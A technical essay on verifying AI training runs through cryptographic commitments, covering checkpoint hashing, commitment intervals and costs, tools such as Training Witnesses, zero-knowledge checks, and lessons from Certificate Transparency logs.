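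Settings, like the salt, need clear boundaries. Without a separator, 12 followed by 3 looks the same as 1 followed by 23. Liu and Sharma use a format that prevents this ambiguity and labels each hash with its purpose, so nobody can pass off one kind of record as another.

### Combining a checkpoint from thousands of chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights and optimizer state. Each machine can hash the pieces on its own chips, and one machine can then combine the hashes into a Merkle root. This avoids gathering a checkpoint of several terabytes on one machine, which would be slow.

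However, the piece of the checkpoint on each machine changes if the developer moves the run to a different number of chips, for example after some chips fail. The same weights would then give a different root. It is better to divide the checkpoint by the structure of the model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the program lays out each block of numbers in the model as one long row, cuts it into chunks of a fixed size, hashes the chunks in parallel on the chips, and combines the results. If the order of blocks and chunks is agreed, the root does not depend on which machine held which part of the model.

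A 10-terabyte checkpoint split into 64-megabyte chunks would have 156,250 hashes, which take up 5 megabytes. The developer could later reveal a single chunk and use 18 hashes to prove that it was part of the committed checkpoint. The tree should also include a list of the blocks and their sizes, so that an auditor notices if one is missing.

### What the developer can commit before training

Before the first step, the developer can commit the configuration, code, dataset, seeds and initial weights. In *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking training by sampling, these commitments determine the batch, seed and learning rate of every later step, so the developer has nothing left to choose during the run.

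A developer that seeds each day's data order from a randomness beacon can't commit to the exact order beforehand, because nobody knows tomorrow's beacon value. It can commit to the data and the shuffling rule instead. The developer still can't choose the order, since the beacon determines it.

Nguyen and colleagues object that researchers rarely know the right settings until they have tried some. If they must commit too early, they will either be stuck with a plan that may not work or write one too vague to mean anything. The paper's solution is to let them experiment freely and commit a full plan only for each run they want verified.

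A large run may also need changes partway through, perhaps a lower learning rate or a different data mix. The developer could commit an amendment before the change takes effect, stating the reason and the step at which it starts. The original plan would stay on record, and the auditor could ask about the difference. The developer can commit metrics, later checkpoints and records of unplanned events only once they exist.

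### Reinforcement learning

Shavit's idea of committing every batch in advance doesn't suit the agent phase, where the model produces much of its own training data. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and a program scores each one as right or wrong.

The developer can still commit much of the process before training starts:

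- the environments, meaning the tasks and the software in which the model attempts them
- the reward code that scores the attempts, and the weights and instructions of any model that helps with scoring
- the rule for choosing tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the random seeds

*Train What You Deploy* (2026) gives an example of the first item. Before training a coding agent, the developers ran all 14,601 environments to find broken ones, then finalized the list of tasks for training and testing.

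As the run goes on, the developer adds what the process produces:

- the sampled outputs, including the model's actions and the replies from its tools
- the score of each output, and whether it went into an update
- the checkpoint or step whose weights produced each output

The seeds can't replace the outputs, because rerunning the model with the same seeds may not reproduce them. Small rounding differences between chips can change a word early in an attempt and everything after it, and a website that the model visited may have changed since. With the outputs on record, the auditor can replay the update without regenerating them, and can also check what the model was doing. Outputs full of terminal commands in a phase called "dialogue tuning" would be strong evidence that the phase was mislabeled.

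If the developer committed only the scores, it could later claim that they came from other tasks.

### Crashes, restarts and branches

Long runs on thousands of chips rarely go smoothly. When a machine fails, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. It may also go back on purpose if the error suddenly rises, then skip some data or lower the learning rate. A log that overwrites the lost steps would look much like backfilling, so an honest record has to keep both versions:

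```
entry 57: checkpoint at step 58,000, continues from entry 56
entry 58: crash at step 58,400
entry 59: restart from entry 57 with a lower learning rate
entry 60: checkpoint at step 59,000, continues from entry 57
```

The chain of commitments still runs in chronological order, from 57 to 60, while "continues from" shows which weights each checkpoint was trained from. The rule must specify whether the 400 lost steps count. They had no effect on the final weights, so a limit on the model's training might exclude them, but a limit on total computing power should include them.

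Developers also branch a run on purpose, for example by training three copies of one checkpoint on different data mixes and continuing with the best. Each branch can have its own chain, starting with a commitment that identifies the shared checkpoint. For the agent rule, the auditor needs every branch that contributed to the final model, including any whose weights the developer averaged into it.

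Some designs do not allow restarts. Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes that the checker rejects any run that stops early. Otherwise a cheat could abort whenever a random check was about to expose it, then try again until it passed. A run of several months could hardly meet that condition. A regulator could instead allow restarts but require an entry for each one, and have the auditor check the abandoned steps as well.

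The auditor also has to confirm that the committed segments and the final model come from the same run. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their design would let a scientist commit segments from one run and submit the final model of another. They suggest comparing hashes to check that each segment starts from the weights where the previous one ended and that the last segment ends with the submitted model. A segment that follows a restart should start from the checkpoint named in its entry.

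## How often to commit, and what it costs

Metrics, checkpoints and sampled outputs appear throughout a run, and each can be changed until the recipient receives a commitment covering it. Committing more often leaves less time for changes. It also costs more, though sending the commitments accounts for very little of that.

### The window for rewriting

Let T be the time between commitments. Let d be the delivery delay, which runs from the moment the developer gathers the records for a commitment until an outsider can vouch that the commitment has arrived. A record made just after one gathering waits almost T for the next, and then d for delivery. The developer can therefore alter it for up to

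```
window = T + d
```

after the event. For an event at a random moment, the average is T/2 + d.

A regulator's log could confirm a commitment within about a second, so a developer that commits hourly would have a window of about an hour to substitute a different record. If the auditor trusts only Bitcoin's blockchain, the confirmation delay d is usually a few hours. Even a developer that commits every ten seconds would then have those few hours to substitute a record, so making the commitment interval T much shorter than d has little benefit.

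How often the developer should commit depends on the kind of rewriting the regulator fears. Even weekly commitments would expose the engineer who changes 35,000 agent steps to 15,000, because he makes the edit months after the run. Quick edits are harder to expose. Suppose a model unexpectedly passes a test for a dangerous ability at three in the afternoon. If the developer commits at midnight, its staff have nine hours to discuss the result and remove it from the metrics. With hourly commitments they have an hour at most, and with a commitment every ten seconds only a program could make the edit in time.

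Someone would have had to write that program beforehand, though, so the developer would be making false entries on time rather than backfilling. No interval is short enough to prevent that. Shortening the interval from a day to an hour therefore seems well worth it, but shortening it further to ten seconds gains much less.

### From once per run to every step

Take a run that lasts 60 days, with steps of 10 seconds and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each commitment is a 32-byte hash.

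| When the developer commits | Commitments | Total size | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 | 32 bytes | 60 days |
| Every day | 60 | 1.9 kB | 24 hours |
| Every checkpoint | 518 | 16.6 kB | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Every hour | 1,440 | 46 kB | 1 hour |
| Every step | 518,400 | 16.6 MB | 10 seconds |

Even the data in the last row is only about the size of a few photographs. If signatures and network headers brought each message to 5 kB, committing at every step would produce 2.6 GB over two months, far less than one checkpoint of a large model.

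A single commitment at the end, as in Keita and Homan's tool, would let the developer rewrite the first day's log two months later.

A commitment at each checkpoint gives the auditor a starting point for replay. Some developers already hash their checkpoints for other reasons. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which separate machines generated the training data and needed a new copy of the model each time it changed. The training machines published a SHA-256 hash with each checkpoint, and the other machines discarded any download that didn't match. Sending the same hash to an outside recipient would have added 32 bytes per checkpoint. But a developer that chooses when to save checkpoints can lengthen the time between commitments, so a rule requiring one at each checkpoint should also set a maximum interval.

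The SciCheck design commits at the end of each epoch. This works for small models that train on the same data many times. A large language model may train on most of its data only once, in which case the first epoch ends when the run does. The agent phase may have no epochs.

The developer can also hash records more often than it sends commitments. For example, it could hash the records of every step, collect each hour's 360 hashes in a Merkle tree, and send the root. The window would still be an hour, but the developer would send only 1,440 commitments and keep the 16.6 MB of step hashes itself.

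### Why Shavit's chips save snapshots at random

In Shavit's scheme, the firmware has a tiny chance at every clock cycle of pausing the chip to take a snapshot of the weights. This random timing keeps the developer from swapping in fake weights just before a snapshot.

Each pause can hold up the whole run, because the chips work through every step together. Shavit therefore wants as few snapshots as the inspections allow, and uses a rate of 0.1 per chip per day as an example. Over a 30-day inspection period, the chance that a given chip saves at least one snapshot is

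```
1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) = 0.95
```

Raising the rate above 0.1 per day could increase this chance to at most 100%, so inspectors would have to examine only about 5% fewer chips. At 0.01 per day, the chance drops to 26%, and they would have to examine nearly four times as many. Even at 0.1 per day, one chip in a cluster of 16,000 would pause about every 54 seconds.

In one version of the design, the chip sends its hash to a trusted server and cannot resume until the server acknowledges the hash. Training then never gets ahead of the commitments, but it stops whenever the server or the connection fails. If 16,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, an hour-long outage would waste $32,000. When the developer's own software sends the commitments, it seems better to let training continue, accept late ones, and require the developer to explain them.

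Random timing does less for commitments made by the developer's software than for those made by the chip's firmware. The firmware reads whatever is in the chip's memory, but the developer's software can hash a false file at any moment. A surprise request from the recipient wouldn't solve this. Shavit points out that if a central server called for snapshots, the developer could swap the weights before passing the signal on to the chip.

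Commitments can follow a fixed schedule if the auditor waits until they arrive before randomly choosing which records to check.

### Hashing a checkpoint of 810 GB

Before sending a commitment, the developer has to read and hash all the data it covers. Settings and metrics take moments, so nearly all the work is in the checkpoints. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so at two bytes per weight, one copy of its weights takes up 810 GB.

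Ordinary processors need several minutes to hash 810 GB. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that computing SHA-256 hashes of 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours. At that rate, 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, 810 GB would take roughly 5 to 10 minutes. Adding processors wouldn't speed up a single SHA-256 hash of one file, because the algorithm needs the result from each block before it can start the next.

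A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing many chunks separately, so an AI chip can hash them in parallel. *Sentry* (2025) describes software that hashes a model directly in the AI chip's memory. In the largest test, with a model of 1.6 billion parameters, an NVIDIA A100 chip computed SHA-256 hashes up to 52 times as fast as an ordinary processor. If that processor hashed 2 GB per second, the A100 hashed up to about 100 GB per second.

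This fits the hashing speed that *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) gives for the newer H100 chip, 80 to 120 GB per second, though the paper doesn't name the hash function. At that speed, one chip would hash 810 GB in 7 to 10 seconds. One chip couldn't hold the whole model, but it wouldn't have to, because a large run already divides the model among its chips.

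The full checkpoint is larger than 810 GB. If the optimizer is Adam and stores its two running averages at four bytes per value, they add 3.24 TB, for a total of about 4 TB. Split across 2,048 servers with eight chips each, that is 2 GB per server, which one ordinary processor core could hash in about a second and a half. Even hourly commitments would not require buying special equipment.

Hashing at every step is more demanding, and memory matters as well as speed. The simplest method in *Sentry* first copies the model into one continuous block, so it needs twice the memory. Another method reads each piece where it is stored, and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model. Chips have little memory to spare during training, so the second method suits them better.

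### Keeping the files until someone asks for them

An auditor can't open a commitment to a checkpoint that the developer has deleted. Berghoff considered storage a small problem in 2020, when a large network had about 134 million parameters. Each checkpoint and its hash tree would need at most 1 GB, or 2 GB with the optimizer state. Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,000 times as many parameters.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues price 81 TB of fast storage at about $50,000 a year, or a little over $600 per terabyte. At that price, keeping a 4 TB checkpoint from each day of the 60-day run would cost about $150,000 a year. Keeping one for every 1,000 steps would cost $1.3 million a year, and one for every step $1.3 billion. Slower archive storage would be cheaper, but keeping a checkpoint for every step would still cost too much.

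The developer can hash many checkpoints and keep only some of them. If the auditor asks about one it didn't keep, the developer reruns training from the last checkpoint kept before that point. Keeping fewer checkpoints saves storage but makes these reruns longer.

Liu and Sharma work out the best balance for a similar problem in their own software. Suppose the developer saves its state every N steps. Each save costs γ, replaying one step costs ε, and the auditor checks a share p of all steps. On average, a replay has to cover (N − 1)/2 steps to reach the one in question, so the cost per training step is

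```
cost = γ/N + p × ε × (N − 1)/2
```

This cost is lowest when N is about √(2γ / (p × ε)). If a save costs as much as replaying one step and the auditor checks 1% of steps, the developer should save about every 14 steps. If the auditor checks one step in 100,000, the developer should save about every 450 steps. If the developer must keep checkpoints for years, γ also includes the cost of storing them, so the best gap between saves is longer.

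This plan depends on replay giving exactly the same weights as the original run. Normally it doesn't, because the chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Even the smallest difference in the weights would change the hash. The developer therefore has to make training exactly repeatable, which can cost more than everything else in this section.

### Training Witnesses

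In September 2026, Liu and Sharma released Training Witnesses, software meant to let researchers prove which data they trained on. It records every update to the weights. Hashing all the weights each time would be too slow, so the software computes a much smaller summary, called a sketch, and hashes that.

A model's weights come in large grids of numbers. The software multiplies each row of a grid by a fixed random matrix, which turns a long row into a short one. As a toy example, suppose a row has three weights and the sketch keeps one number:

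```
s = (2/3) × w1 + (2/3) × w2 + (1/3) × w3
```

Changing any single weight changes s, so a cheat has to change at least two weights to keep s the same, for example by raising w1 by 0.01 and lowering w2 by 0.01. In general, if the sketch keeps k numbers from each row, a change that leaves all k numbers the same has to touch at least k + 1 weights in that row, so small, targeted changes show up in the sketch.

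The record for each step contains the sketches from before and after the update, similar hashes of the optimizer state, and hashes of the training data. A program then uses a hash of this record to decide whether to replay the step. In the tests it replayed about 1% of steps. The choice depends on the finished record, so a trainer can't learn which steps will go unchecked and cheat only on those.

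If a false step leaves the wrong optimizer state, any replay of that step exposes it. With 1% of steps replayed, the chance that 500 such steps all go undetected is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. The proven guarantee is much weaker when a false step changes the weights but leaves the sketch and the optimizer state correct, because the replay compares only one randomly chosen weight exactly. If the change affects a tenth of the weights, each false step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure at the same replay rate, and the chance that all 500 go undetected is 61%.

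Such changes may be hard to produce in practice. Liu and Sharma tried to train a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently while keeping its sketch the same, and the sketch detected every altered model they plotted. In other tests, they added, removed or swapped training text, and replaying 1% of steps caught this almost every time, at least for amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

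All of this depends on the program that makes and signs the records. It runs on the trainer's own machine, and its code is scrambled to make it hard to read or alter. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behavior, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. They don't claim that it is fully secure, and they did not commission a professional audit. They gave the software to an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false but valid certificate, which it had not managed after eight hours. That is a reasonable first test for a research leaderboard, but a large AI company or a government has far more time and skill to break the program, so a regulator shouldn't rely on it alone.

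Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, which they trained on two H100 chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At the same ratio, a run that would otherwise take 60 days would take up to 71. The time and memory needed rose fairly predictably with model size, but a model of 405 billion parameters is about 200 times as large as the largest they tested.

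During the run, the software streams each link of its hash chain to an outside website, which checks the links as they arrive. It does this partly because the full certificate is too large to store conveniently on the training machine. If a trainer changed the software to save the certificate locally, no outside check would limit how long they had to rewrite it before handing it over. The website signs its result once it has verified the whole run. To act as a recipient for a regulator, it would also have to attest to when each link arrived.

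### Hashes from every layer at every step

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have a more ambitious aim. They want to let a developer prove, without revealing a very large model's design, that it trained the model as declared. Before training, the developer commits a description of the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. At every training step, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results from each of the model's layers, producing one Merkle root per set. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so each step would produce 756 roots. The developer links the roots into a chain and publishes the chain as training proceeds.

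Before the run, the auditor chooses a random number, called a seed, and commits to it. When the chain is complete, the auditor signs the end of it and reveals the seed, which determines the steps and values to check. The developer then repeats those parts of the computation and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the published roots. If 1% of all steps were false, a random check of 1,000 steps would have a 0.004% chance of missing them all. But if only one of the 518,400 steps in the 60-day run were false, the check would have a 0.2% chance of including it.

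The design also needs equipment that hashes the traffic between servers, since the developer could otherwise commit to a computation that never took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate what all this would add to a $100 million training run for a model of 405 billion parameters:

| Item | Added cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model of 7 billion parameters with 8 chips |
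| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes faster software |
| Storing the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Calculation |
| Proofs for about 10,600 checks | About 0.33% | Estimate |
| Total | About 2–10% | Estimate |

Only the first row is based on a measurement of complete training steps, and that measurement used a much smaller model. The overhead rose from 1.6% to 8.2% as the length of text the model processed at once increased from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words).

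The total could be higher because large runs usually divide single multiplications among the chips in a server, which the test did not do. The existing settings that make these divided multiplications exactly repeatable reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say in one place that this could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, and in another that the effect is probably small. They propose new software to avoid the loss but have not yet built it.

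The hashing estimate is also uncertain. A simpler version of the hashing software adds 1.6% to 3.3%, and the lower figure depends on improving it. The design uses Poseidon, a hash function that reduces the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs but runs slowly on ordinary hardware. The speed of 80 to 120 GB per second may not apply to Poseidon.

The storage figure is low because the developer keeps only the last 100 copies of the weights, one per step. Each copy is 810 GB, so 100 take up 81 TB. With steps of 10 seconds, the developer would overwrite each copy after about 17 minutes. At the end of the run, an auditor could check a step whose copy had been overwritten only if the developer had also kept ordinary checkpoints and could replay training from them exactly.

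Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version in which the auditor checks each short stretch of the run before the developer deletes the weights, and treats any late answer as a failure. But they estimate that proving one full step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 chips. The developer would therefore have to save the weights for each step the auditor picked, or keep many more than 100 sets of weights.

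Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full training update for a language model using the chips' own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of their plan and estimate that a working prototype is about three years away. The first version of their design also excludes reinforcement learning, so it could not check the agent phase in the example. A regulator that wants to prevent backfilling can have hourly commitments long before the prototype is ready, at a small fraction of the cost.

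### What the timing reveals to rivals

A salted hash hides a record's content, but anyone who sees the commitments arrive can still count and time them. If a developer sent one commitment per step, a rival watching them would learn when the run began, how many steps it had, and how long each took. A gap followed by a burst of commitments would suggest a crash. If the steps suddenly slowed, the developer might have started the agent phase, in which the model attempts long tasks. When the commitments stopped, the rival could guess that a new model was coming. If it also knew the number of chips, perhaps from reports about the data center, it could estimate the total computing power used.

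Commitments at each checkpoint reveal less, but they still show when the developer saves its work and when it has to start again.

The size of a message can also reveal details of the model. *Sentry* can sign one hash for a whole model or include a hash for every layer. With one hash, the signed file is 558 bytes. With a hash for every layer, it is about 12 kB for a model that the software counts as having 38 layers and 294 kB for one with 932. Both come to about 316 bytes per layer, so anyone who saw the size of the file could work out the number of layers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their published chain reveals the number of layers and the length of training, but they argue that regulators already require developers to disclose the number of layers and the approximate scale. However, a disclosure to a regulator isn't necessarily public, and a rival might learn the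 details from the chain months before the model's release.

A fixed schedule hides most of what the timing of commitments would reveal about a run. The developer sends one 32-byte root at the start of every hour, whatever happened in the hour before. The next root covers records of crashes, restarts and changes of plan along with everything else. If there is nothing to report, the developer commits to a salted record that says so, and outsiders can't distinguish that root from any other. To hide the start and end of a run, the developer can keep sending roots between runs.

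A schedule also helps the recipient. If the developer commits only when it saves a checkpoint, a long gap between commitments might mean a broken machine or a withheld record. With hourly commitments, the recipient notices a missing one within the hour and can ask about it while the staff still remember what happened.

A developer with several runs under way could commit them all under one hourly root, which would hide the number of runs from rivals. The regulator still needs that number to make sure each run has only one chain, so the developer could confidentially send the regulator a separate chain for each run and publish only the combined root.

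The recipient can instead combine the commitments from all developers each day and publish one Merkle root, so the public would see a single hash that shows neither who sent commitments nor how many. For anyone who relies on the published root, d grows by up to a day. The regulator's own window stays at about an hour, because it records each commitment on arrival. An outsider who doesn't trust the regulator has to accept the longer window unless the regulator publishes more often, which reveals a little more about the timing.

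## Certificate Transparency as a precedent

A regulator that keeps a log of commitments could delete an inconvenient entry, or show one list to a developer and another to a court. Since 2013, Certificate Transparency has addressed the same problem for website certificates by listing them in public, append-only logs. Anyone can read these logs, and outsiders can catch an operator that removes or alters an entry.

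### The break-in at DigiNotar

A certificate is a signed file that links a website's name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and any authority that browsers trust can issue one for any website. Cloudflare (2025), which runs some of the Certificate Transparency logs, compares this to a castle with 150 doors. Someone who holds a false certificate for a site and can redirect its visitors' traffic can impersonate the site without triggering a browser warning.

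In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the break-in to 17 June and the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of, and believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed one for Google's websites. Attackers used that certificate for weeks against about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, before someone posted it publicly on 28 August.

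The investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't tell whether there were more. Some servers held serial numbers that matched none of DigiNotar's official records. DigiNotar had kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so a lack of suspicious entries didn't rule out further false certificates. A training record on the developer's own disks has the same weakness. Google had no list it could check for certificates issued in its name.

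### From submission to signed tree head

The logs that Google's engineers designed in response don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they let the website's owner find it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify version 2.0 of the protocol. The industry never adopted that version, partly because it was incompatible with existing systems, according to agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025). The main steps are the same in the versions that people use:

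1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time. The authority puts these promises into the finished certificate.
3. The operator adds the entry to a Merkle tree. The time limit for this is the maximum merge delay, which Chrome sets at 24 hours for logs of the original design.
4. At regular intervals, the operator signs the number of entries, the current root and the time. The result is a signed tree head.
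5. Anyone can then ask for an inclusion proof for a certificate, or for a consistency proof, which shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one.

The delay lets authorities issue certificates without waiting for the log's servers to catch up. However, a false certificate could be in use for 48 hours before anyone can see it in the log, because an operator may take the full delay to add the entry and may then hand out a tree head as old as the delay. If the operator never adds the entry, whoever holds the signed promise can prove that the operator broke it. A regulator's signed receipt would give an AI developer the same protection.

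### A consistency proof for seven entries

Suppose a log has three entries on Monday and seven on Tuesday. Let a, b, c, d, e, f and j be the hashes of the seven entries, in order. The trees look like this:

```
Monday                     Tuesday
g = H(a || b)              g = H(a || b)
root3 = H(g || c)          h = H(c || d)
                           k = H(g || h)
                           i = H(e || f)
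                           l = H(i || j)
                           root7 = H(k || l)
```

Someone who saved root3 on Monday now receives root7 and wants to know whether the first three entries are still there. The operator sends four hashes: c, d, g and l. The recipient of the proof makes two calculations:

```
H(g || c)                      must equal root3
H(H(g || H(c || d)) || l)      must equal root7
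```

Both use the same g and c. The first calculation ties them to Monday's entries, because nobody can find different values that give root3. The second shows that the same g and c are part of Tuesday's tree, so the first three entries haven't changed. If the operator had altered the second entry overnight, b would be different and so would g. The new g would then fail the first check, and the old g would fail the second. (The real protocol also puts one prefix before entries and another before pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.)

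A consistency proof for n entries needs at most log2(n) + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. For a billion entries that is 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. A chain of commitments also fixes its earlier entries, but to confirm that the 1,440th hourly commitment follows from the first, an auditor has to recompute every link in between. That is quick for one run but would be impractical for a log with a billion entries.

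### One log, two lists

Consistency proofs don't expose an operator who keeps two separate lists. The operator could show the victim's browser a list that includes a false certificate and show the website's owner a list that doesn't. As long as the operator only adds entries to each list, it can give both of them valid proofs. This is called a split view. Because of it, Laurie and colleagues say that users still have to trust each log unless they can compare what they see.

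Anyone who compares two signed tree heads and finds the same number of entries but different roots has proof that the operator signed two different lists. Services called monitors download every entry, recompute the root and check it against the signed one. *How Certificate Transparency Works* describes monitors and other checkers exchanging what they have seen through a "gossip" protocol, but Laurie and colleagues don't define gossip and leave it as a matter for research.

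Cosigning makes the comparison automatic. A cosigner, or witness, is an outside body that remembers the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if it is valid. Suppose users accept a tree head only if three of five witnesses have signed it. To maintain two lists, the operator would need three signatures for each, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

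As transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* notes, a witness doesn't have to understand the entries in the log it cosigns. This would suit training commitments well, because a foreign government or a rival developer could cosign a regulator's log and learn only how many entries it has.

Chrome requires each web certificate to come with promises from at least two log operators to log it, but doesn't require witness signatures. Hardenize points out that operators could collude to hide a certificate that has the required promises. Chrome therefore also collects reports of certificates whose promised log entries are missing.

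### Why authorities comply

Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject the ones they don't. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* normally requires a certificate that lasts up to 180 days to carry promises from two logs to include it, and a longer one to carry promises from three. Without them, Chrome won't load the website. Safari and Firefox have similar rules. Customers won't pay for a certificate that causes visitors to see an error page, so the authorities comply without further enforcement.

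The rule works even when the lapse is an accident. In December 2025, agwa.name reported that 16 authorities had mishandled a routine switch to new logs and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected, without anyone having to prove intent or hold a hearing. At that time, Chrome didn't treat an unlogged certificate as a violation, and authorities could issue one to a customer who wanted privacy and didn't need it to work in browsers. Chrome has since required authorities to log every public website certificate by 15 June 2026, according to DigiCert, a large authority.

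This kind of enforcement needs software that someone keeps up to date. Chrome stops checking for log promises if it has gone 70 days without a new list of approved logs. Google also warns that some third-party apps rely on lists that are no longer updated and can be made to accept any certificate, logged or not.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the network addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. Outsiders found them in the logs and reported them in early September 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare used the logs to list all twelve, and Fina had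 revoked them all within a day of Cloudflare's staff picking up the report. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

But the first certificate had been issued 18 months earlier. Cloudflare's own monitoring service didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and Cloudflare received too many alerts about its other names for staff to review by hand. The discovery was also partly luck. Most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't check for log promises, so the certificates would have worked there even if Fina hadn't logged them.

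### A flipped bit

Logs can also fail without any dishonesty. On 30 June 2021, Andrew Ayer's monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a DigiCert log called Yeti 2022 and computed a different root from the one DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) describes how Ayer found the cause. One entry didn't match its hash in the tree, so Ayer tried flipping each bit of the correct hash until one version fitted. A single bit had changed before DigiCert signed the root, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

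DigiCert couldn't repair the log, because it would have had to find a certificate that matched the damaged hash or withdraw a root it had already signed. Browsers stopped relying on the log for new certificates, but websites kept working because every certificate also had a promise of inclusion in another log. A regulator's log could fail in the same way, so a developer would be wise to send its commitments to two recipients.

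In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's life. Six of the failures, and probably ten, happened because operators issued promises to include entries before they had added them. In March 2025, for example, DigiCert discovered that entries were missing from its Nessie 2025 log after the database became overloaded. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) says that nobody acted on the alerts until 31 March, probably because of alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

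### Few operators and a cheaper design

Only six organizations ran logs for the main browsers in April 2025, and Cloudflare wrote that losing one or two logs could destabilize the system. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025), published that September, lists five organizations whose logs held most of the world's certificates: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo. Ristić worries that logging has become a bottleneck, since a certificate authority can't issue a working certificate if too few logs respond.

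Static logs, a newer design, are meant to be easier to run. The operator stores the tree as ordinary files that never change, so it doesn't need a large database to answer requests. It also waits, usually for a few seconds, until an entry is in the tree before sending the promise. This nearly eliminates the merge delay, which Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* limits to one minute for static logs. Ristić reports that the first static log costs about $10,000 a year to run.

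Adoption has been quick. DeBlasio (2025) reported in *Discussion* that Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators by November 2025. Almost half of the logs for certificates that expire in early 2027 are static. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, began to favor static logs on 27 March 2026. However, Valsorda (2026) found in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* that most other authorities still relied mainly on logs from Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

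A log of training commitments would be far easier to run than a certificate log. One of Cloudflare's certificate logs received about 70 submissions a second in 2025. If developers had 20 large runs under way and sent a commitment for each every hour, the regulator would receive 480 a day, about as many as Cloudflare's log received in seven seconds. At that rate, the regulator could add each commitment to the tree before sending the receipt, which would avoid the most common cause of failure in Ayer's count.

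### Entries that outsiders can't read

Fina's certificates were public, so Cloudflare could read them. Only Cloudflare could tell that they were false, because it knew it had never asked for them. Some other logs can be checked by anyone. For example, transparency.dev describes a log for device software in which each entry names the source code, so anyone can rebuild the program and compare the hash.

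To an outsider, a training commitment looks like 32 random bytes, so a commitment to a configuration with 15,000 agent steps can't be told apart from a commitment to one with 35,000. Outsiders can check that a commitment arrived every hour and that nobody removed one later, but only an auditor can find a false record, and only after the developer opens the commitment. Making the log public therefore protects much more against dishonesty by the recipient than by the developer.

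The motive for checking also differs. A company has good reason to look for false certificates in its own name, and can pay a monitoring service to do it. A false count of agent steps doesn't harm anyone in particular in a way that would lead them to look for it, so the regulator has to pay for the checking and keep doing it. Cloudflare's lapse suggests that even an expert with its own reputation at stake can easily neglect such checks.

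Dates also matter more for training records than for certificates. "Certificate Transparency" doesn't require a log's entries to be in strict chronological order, and it lets anyone submit an old certificate, because a domain's owner mainly needs to know that a certificate exists. A log with those rules would accept a whole summer's training commitments even if they were all submitted on one afternoon in September. A regulator would have to add rules, such as requiring a single chain of commitments per run, with entries on a fixed hourly schedule.

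Salted training commitments sent on a schedule reveal almost nothing, whereas Certificate Transparency logs reveal the names of websites and internal services that their owners might prefer to keep private.

The biggest difference is what happens when something isn't logged. A false certificate is useful only if the attacker shows it to a browser, which then checks for the logs' promises to include it. A model produces the same answers with or without a committed history, and its users never see that history. A developer therefore loses nothing by leaving an entire run out of the log unless someone refuses to let it use the model.

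### Logs for finished models

Transparency logs already have one use in AI, which is to protect people who download models. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe attackers who upload malicious models under names that resemble those of well-known organizations, and warn that a thief with a stolen password could replace a genuine model. Their remedy uses Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software:

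1. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a certificate for a new signing key, typically valid for ten minutes.
2. The publisher hashes the model's files and signs the hash.
3. Sigstore records the signature in a public log and returns an inclusion proof.
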